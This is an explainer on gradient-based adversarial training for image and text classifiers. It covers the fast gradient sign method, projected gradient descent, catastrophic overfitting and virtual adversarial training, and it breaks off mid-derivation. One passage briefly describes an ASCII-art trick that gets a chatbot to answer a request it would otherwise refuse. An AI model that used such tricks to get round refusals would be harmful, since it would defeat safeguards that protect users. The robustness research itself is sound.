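# Gradient-based adversarial training for text: from the fast gradient sign method to perturbed word embeddings

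## What is an adversarial perturbation, and why is text a hard case?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. The change is an adversarial perturbation, a vector r added to the input. Gradient-based adversarial training is a family of methods that use these perturbations to train neural networks. For each training input, they compute a small perturbation that makes the network's answer worse, and the network learns to give the right answer despite it.

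These methods were first developed for images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which finds an adversarial perturbation in a single step. Virtual adversarial training, which does not need the correct label, followed in 2015. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) applied both methods to text by perturbing the vectors that represent words inside a network, rather than the words themselves. Later researchers applied the idea to translation systems and large language models. There have been doubts throughout about whether finding the worst direction of change is worth the computation, and whether a network that withstands perturbed vectors also withstands reworded sentences.

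### A classifier and its two gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, such as a film review, and returns a probability for each possible answer, perhaps 0.9 for "positive" and 0.1 for "negative". These probabilities also depend on the function's weights, a large set of adjustable numbers written as θ. The probability of answer y is written as p(y | x; θ). Each training example comes with a correct answer, called its label.

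Training uses a loss to measure how wrong the classifier is. The usual choice is −log p(y | x; θ), the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. The loss is 0.105 when this probability is 0.9, 0.693 when it is 0.5, and 2.303 when it is 0.1. It is zero only when the probability is 1.

A gradient gives, for each adjustable number, the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. Ordinary training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. It holds the data fixed, changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Miyato and colleagues took 15,000 such steps to train their film-review classifier. Adversarial methods hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the same loss with respect to each number in the input. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in a network,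 can compute both.

A toy classifier with two inputs and two weights illustrates the difference. It computes s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and assigns the correct class the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). With weights (2, −0.5) and input (1, 2), the sum is 1, the probability is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313. The gradient with respect to the weights is −(1 − p) times the input, or (−0.269, −0.538), so a training step raises both weights. The gradient with respect to the input is −(1 − p) times the weights, or (−0.538, 0.134), so an attacker who cannot change the weights can increase the loss by lowering the first input and raising the second. Changing each by 0.1 raises the loss from 0.313 to 0.387.

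### How small is small?

The size of a perturbation has to be limited, because a large enough change can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and a classifier that then labels it "dog" has made no mistake. The methods therefore fix a budget, ε, which is the maximum size of the perturbation under a stated norm, or measure of length.

Two norms matter here. The maximum norm of a vector is its largest entry, ignoring signs. The Euclidean norm is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For r = (0.3, −0.4), the maximum norm is 0.4 and the Euclidean norm is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The two norms can differ much more when a vector has many entries. If every pixel in an image of 28 by 28 pixels (784 numbers) changes by 0.01, the maximum norm of the change is 0.01 and the Euclidean norm is 0.28. A change of 0.28 to a single pixel has the same Euclidean norm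 but a maximum norm 28 times as large. A limit on the maximum norm therefore allows faint changes everywhere, whereas a limit on the Euclidean norm lets a perturbation concentrate on a few places.

For images, there is a decent argument for using the maximum norm. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a digital image with 8 bits per pixel discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range from darkest to brightest, so a classifier should not react to a perturbation whose every entry is smaller than that. Experimenters often allow larger perturbations. In *Position*, an assessment of the field, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give 8/255 per pixel as a typical limit.

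In either case, the norm is a stand-in for human perception. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) writes the usual condition as ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, which is meant to capture changes a person would not notice. It does so imperfectly. A slightly rotated photograph, for instance, looks much the same to a person but may lie far outside the budget ε. Rando and colleagues therefore treat good behaviour within the budget as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

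### Adversarial examples from spam to photographs

The first targets of adversarial attacks were texts, according to Biggio and Roli (2017) in *Wild Patterns*, about a decade before the image work of 2013 or 2014 with which accounts of the subject tend to begin. Spammers were already misspelling suspicious words and padding their messages with innocent ones when Dalvi and colleagues studied the problem formally in 2004, followed closely by Lowd and Meek. They showed that a few well-chosen edits could get an email past a linear spam filter, which essentially adds up a score for each word, while keeping the message readable. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, goes back further, to work by Kearns and Li in 1988.

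In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues, and independently a group around Biggio, began using gradients with respect to the input to search for damaging changes. Szegedy's group applied the search to deep networks for recognising images and coined the term "adversarial example". They looked for the perturbation with the smallest Euclidean norm that would make the network assign a chosen wrong class while keeping the pixels inside their valid range. They solved this minimisation problem with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm that takes many steps and uses the gradients from earlier steps to estimate how the loss surface curves.

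The search worked reliably. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, people could not tell the altered images from the originals. The same altered image often fooled other networks too, including those with a different architecture or trained on a different part of the data, which made it hard to dismiss the errors as quirks of a single model. A shallow linear classifier had the same weakness, so the problem was not limited to deep networks.

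Szegedy's group also trained a network on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. It overfitted somewhat less, meaning that it relied less on accidents of its training examples and so did better on new ones. The effect was strongest when the group perturbed the network's hidden layers, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, rather than the pixels. That result came from one type of network, but it is an early hint that a useful perturbation need not correspond to any input a person could supply.

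L-BFGS was hard to use in adversarial training because it takes so much computation. Ordinary training computes one gradient for an example and moves on. With L-BFGS, each example first needs its own optimisation, so a thirty-step search takes thirty gradients before the weights can change once. The resulting perturbations are soon out of date, because the network's weak points shift as its weights change. Goodfellow and colleagues give this heavy computation as part of the reason why nobody had shown that adversarial training could improve on dropout, a standard regulariser that switches off random parts of a network during training. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the fast gradient sign method takes much less computation than L-BFGS but succeeds less often, especially against a defender who expects it.

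### Why a word cannot change by one per cent

A grey pixel can change from 0.50 to 0.51 and still be a grey pixel, but words have no intermediate values. The simplest way to give a word to a network is a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, with 1 for the word itself and 0 for all the others. If the vocabulary is "good", "great", "terrible" and "film", then "great" is (0, 1, 0, 0). Moving it a hundredth of the way towards "good" gives (0.01, 0.99, 0, 0), which doesn't represent any word. Miyato and colleagues write that the set of such vectors "does not admit infinitesimal perturbation".

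*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, identifies two difficulties with text. It is unclear how to measure the distance between two words or sentences, and how to minimise that distance with gradients when the input is discrete. One-hot vectors illustrate both. Any two different words differ by exactly 1 in the maximum norm and by √2, about 1.41, in the Euclidean norm, so "great" is as far from "good" as it is from "terrible". A maximum-norm limit below 1 therefore rules out every sentence except the original, while a limit of 1 allows every sentence of the same length. Gradients can still help choose which character or word to swap, as in HotFlip, a method from 2018. But a swap can't be made partially, and the gradient at the old word only roughly predicts the loss at the new one.

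Inside the network, however, words become continuous. A neural text model first looks up each word's embedding, a vector of real numbers that represents it. The embeddings form the rows of a matrix V, and multiplying a word's one-hot vector by V picks out its row. In the film-review experiments of Miyato and colleagues, each embedding had 256 entries and the average review had 239 words, so a typical review entered the rest of the network as about 61,000 real numbers. Gradient methods can work on these numbers because each can change by a small amount, such as one per cent, and the loss has a slope with respect to each. But the altered vector will usually fall between the embeddings of real words and match none of them.

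Attacks that edit the text itself are also easier to notice and can change its meaning. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) observes that people rarely perceive a change to pixels, whereas they can easily see a changed letter or a replaced word, and a spelling checker may catch it. The edit can also change the right answer. If "the film is good" becomes "the film is bad", a classifier that switches from positive to negative is correct. An attack must leave the right answer unchanged, and limiting the size of the edit doesn't guarantee this, whichever norm is used to measure it.

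Researchers therefore replace the norm ball with a set of permitted neighbours. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) uses N(S) for the set of sentences that count as small variations of a sentence S, and describes defining this set as a great challenge. A common rule allows a word to be replaced only by words with similar embeddings. Limiting the number of changed characters is not a safe alternative, because changing a single character can turn one word into another and lead a text-to-image system to draw a different object. A large change to the text can also leave its meaning intact. In an attack described by NIST, someone writes a forbidden word as ASCII art, a picture made of keyboard characters, and the chatbot answers a request it would refuse if the word were written normally.

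*Evasion Attacks* (2026) still lists discreteness and the need to preserve meaning as differences between text and images, and adds sensitivity to tokenisation. Tokenisation splits text into the words and word fragments, or tokens, that a modern model takes as input. For large language models, Rando and colleagues find that researchers almost always drop the perturbation budget, because a harmful answer is a failure however the user obtained it.

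### Defence and regularisation

There are two different reasons to train on perturbed inputs. One is defence, which means making a model hold up against somebody who is trying to fool it. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) distinguishes this from general robustness, which concerns accidental variation such as everyday noise in the data. The other reason is regularisation, where there is no attacker and the perturbations are used to improve accuracy on ordinary new data. A defence has to lower the error rate on attacked inputs, preferably under an attack designed to beat that defence, while a regulariser has to lower it on unperturbed inputs.

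Defending against attacks and improving accuracy on clean data are goals that can conflict, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. NIST counts adversarial training among the few defences that have held up, but reports that it usually lowers accuracy on clean data. Miyato and colleagues wanted to improve that accuracy, and they say in their introduction that they do not claim their method as a defence. They offered it "exclusively as a means of regularizing a text classifier" because a perturbed embedding does not correspond to any word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer. Their caution seems right, since even for images, where attacker and defender work with the same pixels, robustness to small norm-bounded changes remains largely unsolved, according to Rando and colleagues.

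### Learning from text without labels

Regularisation matters most when labels are scarce, as they usually are for text. Someone has to read each review to label it, but unlabelled reviews are plentiful. Supervised learning uses only labelled examples, unsupervised learning uses none, and semi-supervised learning combines a small labelled set with a larger unlabelled one. Miyato and colleagues used a film-review collection with 25,000 labelled training reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones. Their collection of Reuters news stories had 15,564 labelled training articles and 668,640 unlabelled ones.

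The loss defined above is no help with the unlabelled articles, because it needs the correct answer. What one can still measure is how much the classifier's output moves when the input does. The standard yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution q is from another, p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), summed over the classes i.

Suppose a classifier gives a review the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and, after a perturbation, (0.6, 0.4). The KL divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.226. If the output had changed only to (0.8, 0.2), the divergence would be about 0.037, and if the output had stayed the same, it would be zero. KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, because it depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping them in the first example gives about 0.311.

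KL divergence is, however, closely related to the loss. If p puts all its probability on the correct label, the formula reduces to −log q(correct label), which is the loss itself. A penalty on KL divergence can therefore train the classifier on an unlabelled review, using the classifier's own earlier output in place of the label. If that earlier output is wrong, the penalty will reinforce the mistake.

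## How does the fast gradient sign method work, and what did it show on images?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one gradient per example, while the L-BFGS search needs many. FGSM treats the loss near a training example as a linear function of the input, for which a simple formula gives the most damaging perturbation.

### One gradient, two budgets

Write L(x) for the loss at input x, with the weights and the correct label held fixed, and g for its gradient with respect to x. For a small perturbation r,

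L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + g·r,

where g·r is the dot product, g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … over all the entries. Since L(x) does not depend on r, the attacker's problem is to make g·r as large as the budget allows.

Under a maximum-norm budget, each entry of r can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the other entries do. The term gᵢrᵢ is then largest when rᵢ equals ε for a positive gᵢ and −ε for a negative one. Taking all the entries together gives FGSM:

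r = ε · sign(g).

Under the linear approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Only the signs of those entries affect r, so a pixel that barely influences the loss changes by as much as one that influences it strongly.

Under a Euclidean budget the entries have to share the allowance. The dot product equals ‖g‖ times ‖r‖ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the best r points along g and uses the whole length:

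r = ε · g/‖g‖.

The fast gradient method changes the most influential input entries the most, and the predicted rise in loss is ε‖g‖. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) list it among one-step attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* and credit it to Miyato's work on virtual adversarial training. It later became the usual method for text.

The attack on the toy classifier in the previous section, which lowered one input by 0.1 and raised the other by 0.1, was an FGSM step with ε = 0.1. The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.067, and it actually rises by 0.074. The Euclidean step with the same ε, (−0.097, 0.024), raises the loss by 0.060.

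In an input with n entries, the sign step has Euclidean length ε√n, while a Euclidean step has length ε. This difference probably explains a poor result for the Euclidean step in a comparison by Kurakin and colleagues on ImageNet. They apparently used the same ε for both steps, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. With ε = 16, a Euclidean step spread over hundreds of thousands of pixel values hardly changes any of them. After training with the Euclidean step, the network classified only 22.5% of images correctly under a sign-based attack with ε = 16, no better than a network with ordinary training.

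### Many small changes add up

Suppose a linear classifier for images of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 weights, each 0.05 or −0.05. It computes a score s = w·x and gives the correct class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For an image with a score of 3, that probability is 0.953. An attacker with ε = 0.25 changes every pixel by 0.25 in the direction that lowers the score. Each change lowers the score by only 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125, but all 784 together lower it by 9.8, to −6.8. The probability falls to about 0.001.

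Now suppose a coin toss decides the direction for each pixel instead. Every pixel still changes by 0.25, but most of the contributions cancel. The average shift in the score is zero, and its standard deviation is 0.0125 × √784 = 0.35. A shift two standard deviations below average lowers the score only to 2.3, where the probability is still 0.909. The worst case is 28 standard deviations away, so random noise would almost never produce it.

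Goodfellow and colleagues generalized this argument. If the weights have average magnitude m, the worst perturbation shifts the output by εmn, which grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n, while the maximum norm of the perturbation stays at ε. A linear model with enough inputs will therefore have adversarial examples. They proposed that neural networks have them for the same reason, since designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. Earlier researchers had attributed adversarial examples to extreme nonlinearity.

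The attack worked about as well as the argument suggests. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a logistic-regression model that separated 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate had a 99% error rate after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25. The method is exact for this model because the loss depends on the input only through a linear score. With the same ε, a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the pixel range and plainly visible, but MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits.

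### Training on the perturbed images

To use these examples in training, Goodfellow and colleagues mixed the ordinary loss with the loss on the perturbed input:

α L(x) + (1 − α) L(x + ε · sign(g)).

They set α to 0.5 and tried no other value. They recomputed the perturbations at every training step so that these always matched the current weights. One backward pass computes g and a second computes the weight gradient at the perturbed input, so a step takes roughly twice as much computation as an ordinary one.

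Logistic regression makes it possible to see exactly what this does. Let the label y be 1 or −1 and call y(w·x + b) the margin, which is positive when the answer is right. The loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)). An attacker with a maximum-norm budget can subtract at most ε‖w‖₁ from the margin, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case loss is therefore

log(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − margin)).

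This resembles L1 weight decay, a standard regulariser that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, except that here the penalty is inside the logarithm, where a large enough margin can cancel it. In the 784-weight example, ε‖w‖₁ is 9.8. An image with a margin of 3 has a worst-case loss of about 6.8, but one with a margin of 15 has a worst-case loss of only 0.0055. Weight decay adds the same penalty in both cases. It also overestimates the damage a perturbation can do to classifiers with many classes, because a single perturbation usually can't do the most damage to every class at once. When Goodfellow's group applied L1 decay to the first layer of a maxout network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 left the training error above 5%, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25.

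On clean MNIST images, adversarial training reduced error from 0.94% to 0.84% for a maxout network that already used dropout. That difference is ten images out of 10,000, which is weak evidence on its own. The group then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used its error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training. Four of five runs had an error of 0.77% and the fifth had 0.83%, an average of 0.782%. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and had an error of 1.14%. This larger gain is more convincing and suggests that the perturbations made the extra capacity useful.

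The error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network was still 81.4% confident, on average, when it was wrong. Training with random noise didn't have this effect, which suggests that the direction of the perturbation mattered a great deal for resistance to this attack. One control network, trained with ε added to or subtracted from each pixel at random, misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images. Another, trained with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, misclassified 90.4%.

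Two other variations worked less well. The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so training cannot account for how the perturbation changes with the weights. Smoother perturbations, such as adding the scaled gradient, remove this limitation, but they regularised the network less. The other variation was to perturb hidden layers. If the hidden values had no upper limit, the network could make them so large that a perturbation of fixed size became negligible. Szegedy's group had obtained its better results from hidden layers with sigmoid units, whose values are bounded.

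The gain in clean accuracy did not carry over to ImageNet. When Kurakin and colleagues trained a large classifier there with a one-step attack, clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. They suggest that a regulariser helps when labelled examples are few and overfitting is the main problem, but does little for a network that still makes many mistakes on its training data. If they are right, the method is more promising for text classification with few labels than it was for ImageNet.

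### Is linearity really the cause?

Goodfellow and colleagues had other evidence for the linear explanation besides the success of their attack. When they moved an image along the FGSM direction, the network's raw class scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε. Different models also tended to make the same mistakes. When a maxout network and a simple linear classifier were both wrong, they predicted the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near particular points, matched the maxout network's wrong class in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong.

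Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption of linearity directly. Many image networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into regions within which the network is exactly linear. Their algorithm, ExactLine, takes two inputs and finds every point where the line between them crosses from one region to the next. The line between an image and its FGSM version crossed many regions, whereas under the strict form of the linear explanation both would lie in the same one. In normally trained networks, lines in the FGSM direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as lines in a random direction, although the ratio was 0.99 or lower for a quarter of the FGSM lines.

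A network could have many linear pieces along the path to an adversarial example and still be nearly linear there, if the slope hardly changed from one piece to the next. Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the path, and found an average error of more than 250%. This is strong evidence that the tangent at an image does not describe the network well all the way to the adversarial example. It does not refute the argument that many small changes add up, since a direction can raise the loss a great deal even if the slope varies along the way. But it means that FGSM's perturbation is generally not the worst one within the budget.

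Researchers still don't agree on why adversarial examples exist. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) lists the linear theory as the first of several proposed explanations. Another is that networks rely on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label but people cannot perceive. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and interfere. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects these two ideas through adversarial training, which makes a network drop its non-robust features and so leaves fewer features to pack together.

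### Label leaking

A network trained against one fixed formula can learn to recognise the changes that formula makes to images. Kurakin and colleagues found this on ImageNet. Their FGSM-trained network classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, getting between 86.2% and 88.7% of them right, depending on ε, compared with 76.6% of clean images.

They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, and the signs of that gradient form a simple, predictable pattern in the image. The network can learn to read the label from the pattern. The effect disappeared when they used one-step attacks that did not need the correct label, so they recommended using the network's most likely answer instead. However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found the same effect without the true labels, and suggests another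 cause: after one-step training, a step along the clean image's gradient can lower the loss.

Label leaking makes FGSM a poor test of a network trained on FGSM examples. Kurakin's group also found label leaking in the 2014 MNIST network, but at ε = 0.3 it affected only 79 of 10,000 test images, too few to account for the network's improvement.

One-step training gave almost no protection against attacks that take several steps. Without leaking, it raised accuracy on one-step adversarial images from 29.5% to 73.9% at ε = 16. Under an attack that repeated the same kind of step many times, the trained network's accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. The group also tried training on the multi-step examples, but it did not help, and they thought that much larger networks might be necessary.

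### Projected gradient descent

Multi-step training succeeded a year later, on smaller images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began by stating the goal as a single optimisation problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(x + r) over all r within the budget ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. FGSM solves the inner problem exactly if the loss is linear. For a loss that curves, Mądry's group used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small steps and looks at the gradient again after each one:

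1. Choose a random starting perturbation r, with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient g at the perturbed input x + r.
3. Add α · sign(g) to r, where the step size α is smaller than ε.
4. Project r back into the budget by clipping each entry to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Update the network's weights using the loss at the final x + r.

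Suppose ε is 8, α is 2 and one pixel starts with a perturbation of 5. If the gradient there is positive for two steps, the perturbation rises to 7 and then to 9, which the projection cuts to 8. If the gradient is negative at this new point, the next step lowers the perturbation to 6. FGSM cannot make such a correction, because it computes the gradient only at the original image. Under a Euclidean budget, step 3 adds α · g/‖g‖, and step 4 shortens r to length ε if it is longer.

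PGD may also miss the worst perturbation, since it can stop at a point that is only the worst in its own neighbourhood. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to do much better, though they accepted that some isolated, much worse perturbation could exist.

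On MNIST, they trained with ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. The network classified 98.8% of clean images correctly and 89.3% under their strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. Results were much weaker on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. After training with seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8 out of 255, accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same architecture had reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so the defence lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. Network size also mattered, as small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image.

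The main drawback is the computation required. With seven attack steps, each weight update takes eight gradients, compared with two for FGSM training and one for ordinary training. Another group's rerun of the original CIFAR-10 code took about 83 hours on a single graphics card.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) revisited whether one gradient step might be enough for adversarial training. Their network trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, had 85.18% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under PGD. When they changed only the starting point of the FGSM step, to a random position within the budget, accuracy under PGD rose to 44.01%, and to 46.06% with a longer step of 10/255. Training took 12 minutes, while PGD training with the same shortcuts for speed took 69 minutes and reached 50.69% under PGD.

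With a step of 16/255, accuracy under PGD was zero again. Wong and colleagues found that in these failures, a network gains real robustness for many epochs (passes through the training data) and then suddenly loses it all, often within one epoch. They named this catastrophic overfitting.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured what changes at that moment, which came around epoch 23 in their run. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also tracked gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the image's perturbation budget. A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, as they would if the loss were linear. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

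Training had curved the loss surface around each image, so the gradient at the image no longer pointed to where the loss was high. The FGSM step therefore produced a harmless perturbation, and training continued as if the network could resist the attack. This doesn't require a deep network. In a network with one layer and four filters, the cause was a single filter that amplified fine noise, and setting it to zero restored most of the alignment, from 0.08 to 0.71.

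Wong's group thought a random start helped because it made the perturbations more varied, since FGSM from the original image only reaches the corners of the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave fairly convincing evidence against this. They forced the perturbations from PGD training onto the corners as well, and robustness barely changed (50.64% against 50.48%). They argue that the random start helps because it makes the average perturbation shorter, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Plain FGSM with its step reduced to 7/255 did about as well as FGSM with a random start (45.35% against 45.60%). *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a different explanation, that the random start lets training recover after it has begun to collapse.

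Even with the random start, accuracy under PGD returned to zero at ε = 10/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a term to the loss that penalizes low gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse even at ε = 16/255, but made training about three times slower than with FGSM, losing much of the time saved by using a single step.

Someone who uses the method only as a regulariser may not notice catastrophic overfitting, because clean accuracy often stays high or improves when it happens. But the perturbations would no longer make the examples harder, so the method would amount to ordinary training with twice the computation.

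### Single-step training in 2026

Researchers have kept working on adversarial training for images that takes less compute, mostly by looking for ways to avoid this collapse. *SORA* (2026) groups the remedies by strategy, such as adding random noise or adapting the step size. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods with the same networks, data and training schedule. They tested them with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks with no settings to tune. Some of their CIFAR-10 results, with ε = 8/255, appear below.

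| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 |
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 |
| LIET (single-step) | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 |
| NuAT (single-step) | 80.98% | 50.10% | 2,937 |

LIET removes label information during training, and NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Both come within half a point of the best PGD result in well under half the time. Plain FGSM looks better here than in the 2020 experiments partly because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against PGD on validation images, which can be a version from before a run collapses.

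Reliability is still a problem. Results for FGSM with a random start had a standard deviation of more than five points across three runs on CIFAR-10. NuAT did well on CIFAR-10 but fell to 14.41% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. PGD with averaged weights reached 26.90% there.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights at short intervals and found that the collapse took about 75 batches of images. Pan also saved a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones removed 69% to 77% of the robustness but changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, so the loss did almost nothing to push the weights back.

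The remedy is to check accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack on validation images after each epoch and, if it has fallen more than eight points below its best value, reset the weights to their running average. Combined with a single-step method that keeps the outputs on clean and perturbed images close together, this reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, level with the best PGD result, in about half the time.

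None of the four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, but Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The reset could not fix plain FGSM training, because there the average drifts along with the weights. In one run during development, robustness disappeared on the test images while the validation check still showed no problem.

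## How does virtual adversarial training find a direction without a label?

Unlike FGSM, which needs the correct label, virtual adversarial training (VAT) looks for the small change to an input that most alters the classifier's own output, so it also works on unlabelled examples. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) later tested it on harder images and compared it more carefully with random noise.

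### The classifier's prediction in place of the label

For an input x and a perturbation r, let D(r) be the KL divergence between the classifier's output before and after the perturbation:

D(r) = KL( p(y | x; θ) ‖ p(y | x + r; θ) ).

The virtual adversarial perturbation is the r that maximizes D(r) among those with Euclidean norm at most ε. It is called "virtual" because the method uses the model's current prediction in place of the true label. If that prediction put all its probability on the true label, the method would reduce to adversarial training.

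Miyato and colleagues defined the local distributional smoothness of a classifier at x as the negative of this largest divergence. It is zero if no perturbation within the budget changes the output, and it falls as the output becomes more sensitive. (The 2017 paper keeps the name but drops the minus sign.) Training then minimises

average loss on labelled examples + α × average of the largest D(r) on all examples.

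The second average includes the unlabelled examples. The group fixed α at 1 in nearly all its experiments and tuned only ε.

Relying on the classifier's own predictions does little harm early in training, because an untrained network gives nearly the same output everywhere and no small perturbation changes that output much. Once the labelled examples have made the predictions differ between classes, D(r) becomes large near the boundary between them, and the penalty pushes the boundary away from the data. In a two-dimensional demonstration with eight labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points, the boundary at first cut through the clusters. VAT gradually moved it into the gap between them, until points in the same cluster mostly shared a label. This depends on the classes being separated by gaps, and if they overlap, the penalty can move the boundary to the wrong place.

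The penalty applies to the model's outputs, so it doesn't depend on how the model is parameterized. For linear regression with noise variance σ², the largest divergence is ε²‖θ‖²/(2σ²), which has the same form as L2 weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights. But if each weight were written as the cube of another number, weight decay on the new numbers would favour a different model, while VAT would not.

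### Why an ordinary gradient step fails

The fast gradient method cannot find a direction here because it steps along the gradient of the divergence D at r = 0, which is always zero. D is zero at r = 0 and never negative, so r = 0 is a minimum. Computed directly, the gradient there is −Σ pᵢ∇log pᵢ, which equals −Σ∇pᵢ, and this is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.

With no slope to follow, the worst direction depends on curvature. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

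D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of D at r = 0. An eigenvector of H is a direction u that H stretches without turning, so that Hu = λu, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. None of the eigenvalues can be negative here, because r = 0 is a minimum.

Since H is symmetric, any r is a sum of perpendicular unit eigenvectors with some coefficients cᵢ. Then rᵀHr = Σλᵢcᵢ², while the budget requires Σcᵢ² ≤ ε². The best use of the budget is to spend all of it on the dominant eigenvector u₁, the one with the largest eigenvalue λ₁. This gives

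r = εu₁ and D(r) ≈ ½ε²λ₁.

In this approximation the full penalty is ½αε²λ₁, so doubling ε has the same effect as quadrupling α. Tuning only one of them can therefore be enough, at least while ε is small.

### Finding the eigenvector without building the matrix

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the Hessian has more than nine million entries, and the time to compute its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the input size. VAT avoids this computation with two standard numerical methods.

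The first is power iteration, which starts from a random unit vector d, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication scales the part of d along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so d gradually turns toward the dominant eigenvector, u₁. Suppose the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, and d starts with equal parts of both eigenvectors. The ratio of the parts becomes 4 to 1 after one step and 16 to 1 after two, so the angle between d and u₁ shrinks from 45° to 14° and then to 3.6°. Convergence is slow when the two largest eigenvalues are close, and it fails if d starts exactly perpendicular to u₁, which practically never happens with a random start.

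The second method, finite differences, supplies the product Hd without H itself. This product is the rate at which the gradient of D changes as r moves away from zero along d. For a tiny step ξ,

Hd ≈ [∇D(ξd) − ∇D(0)] / ξ = ∇D(ξd) / ξ,

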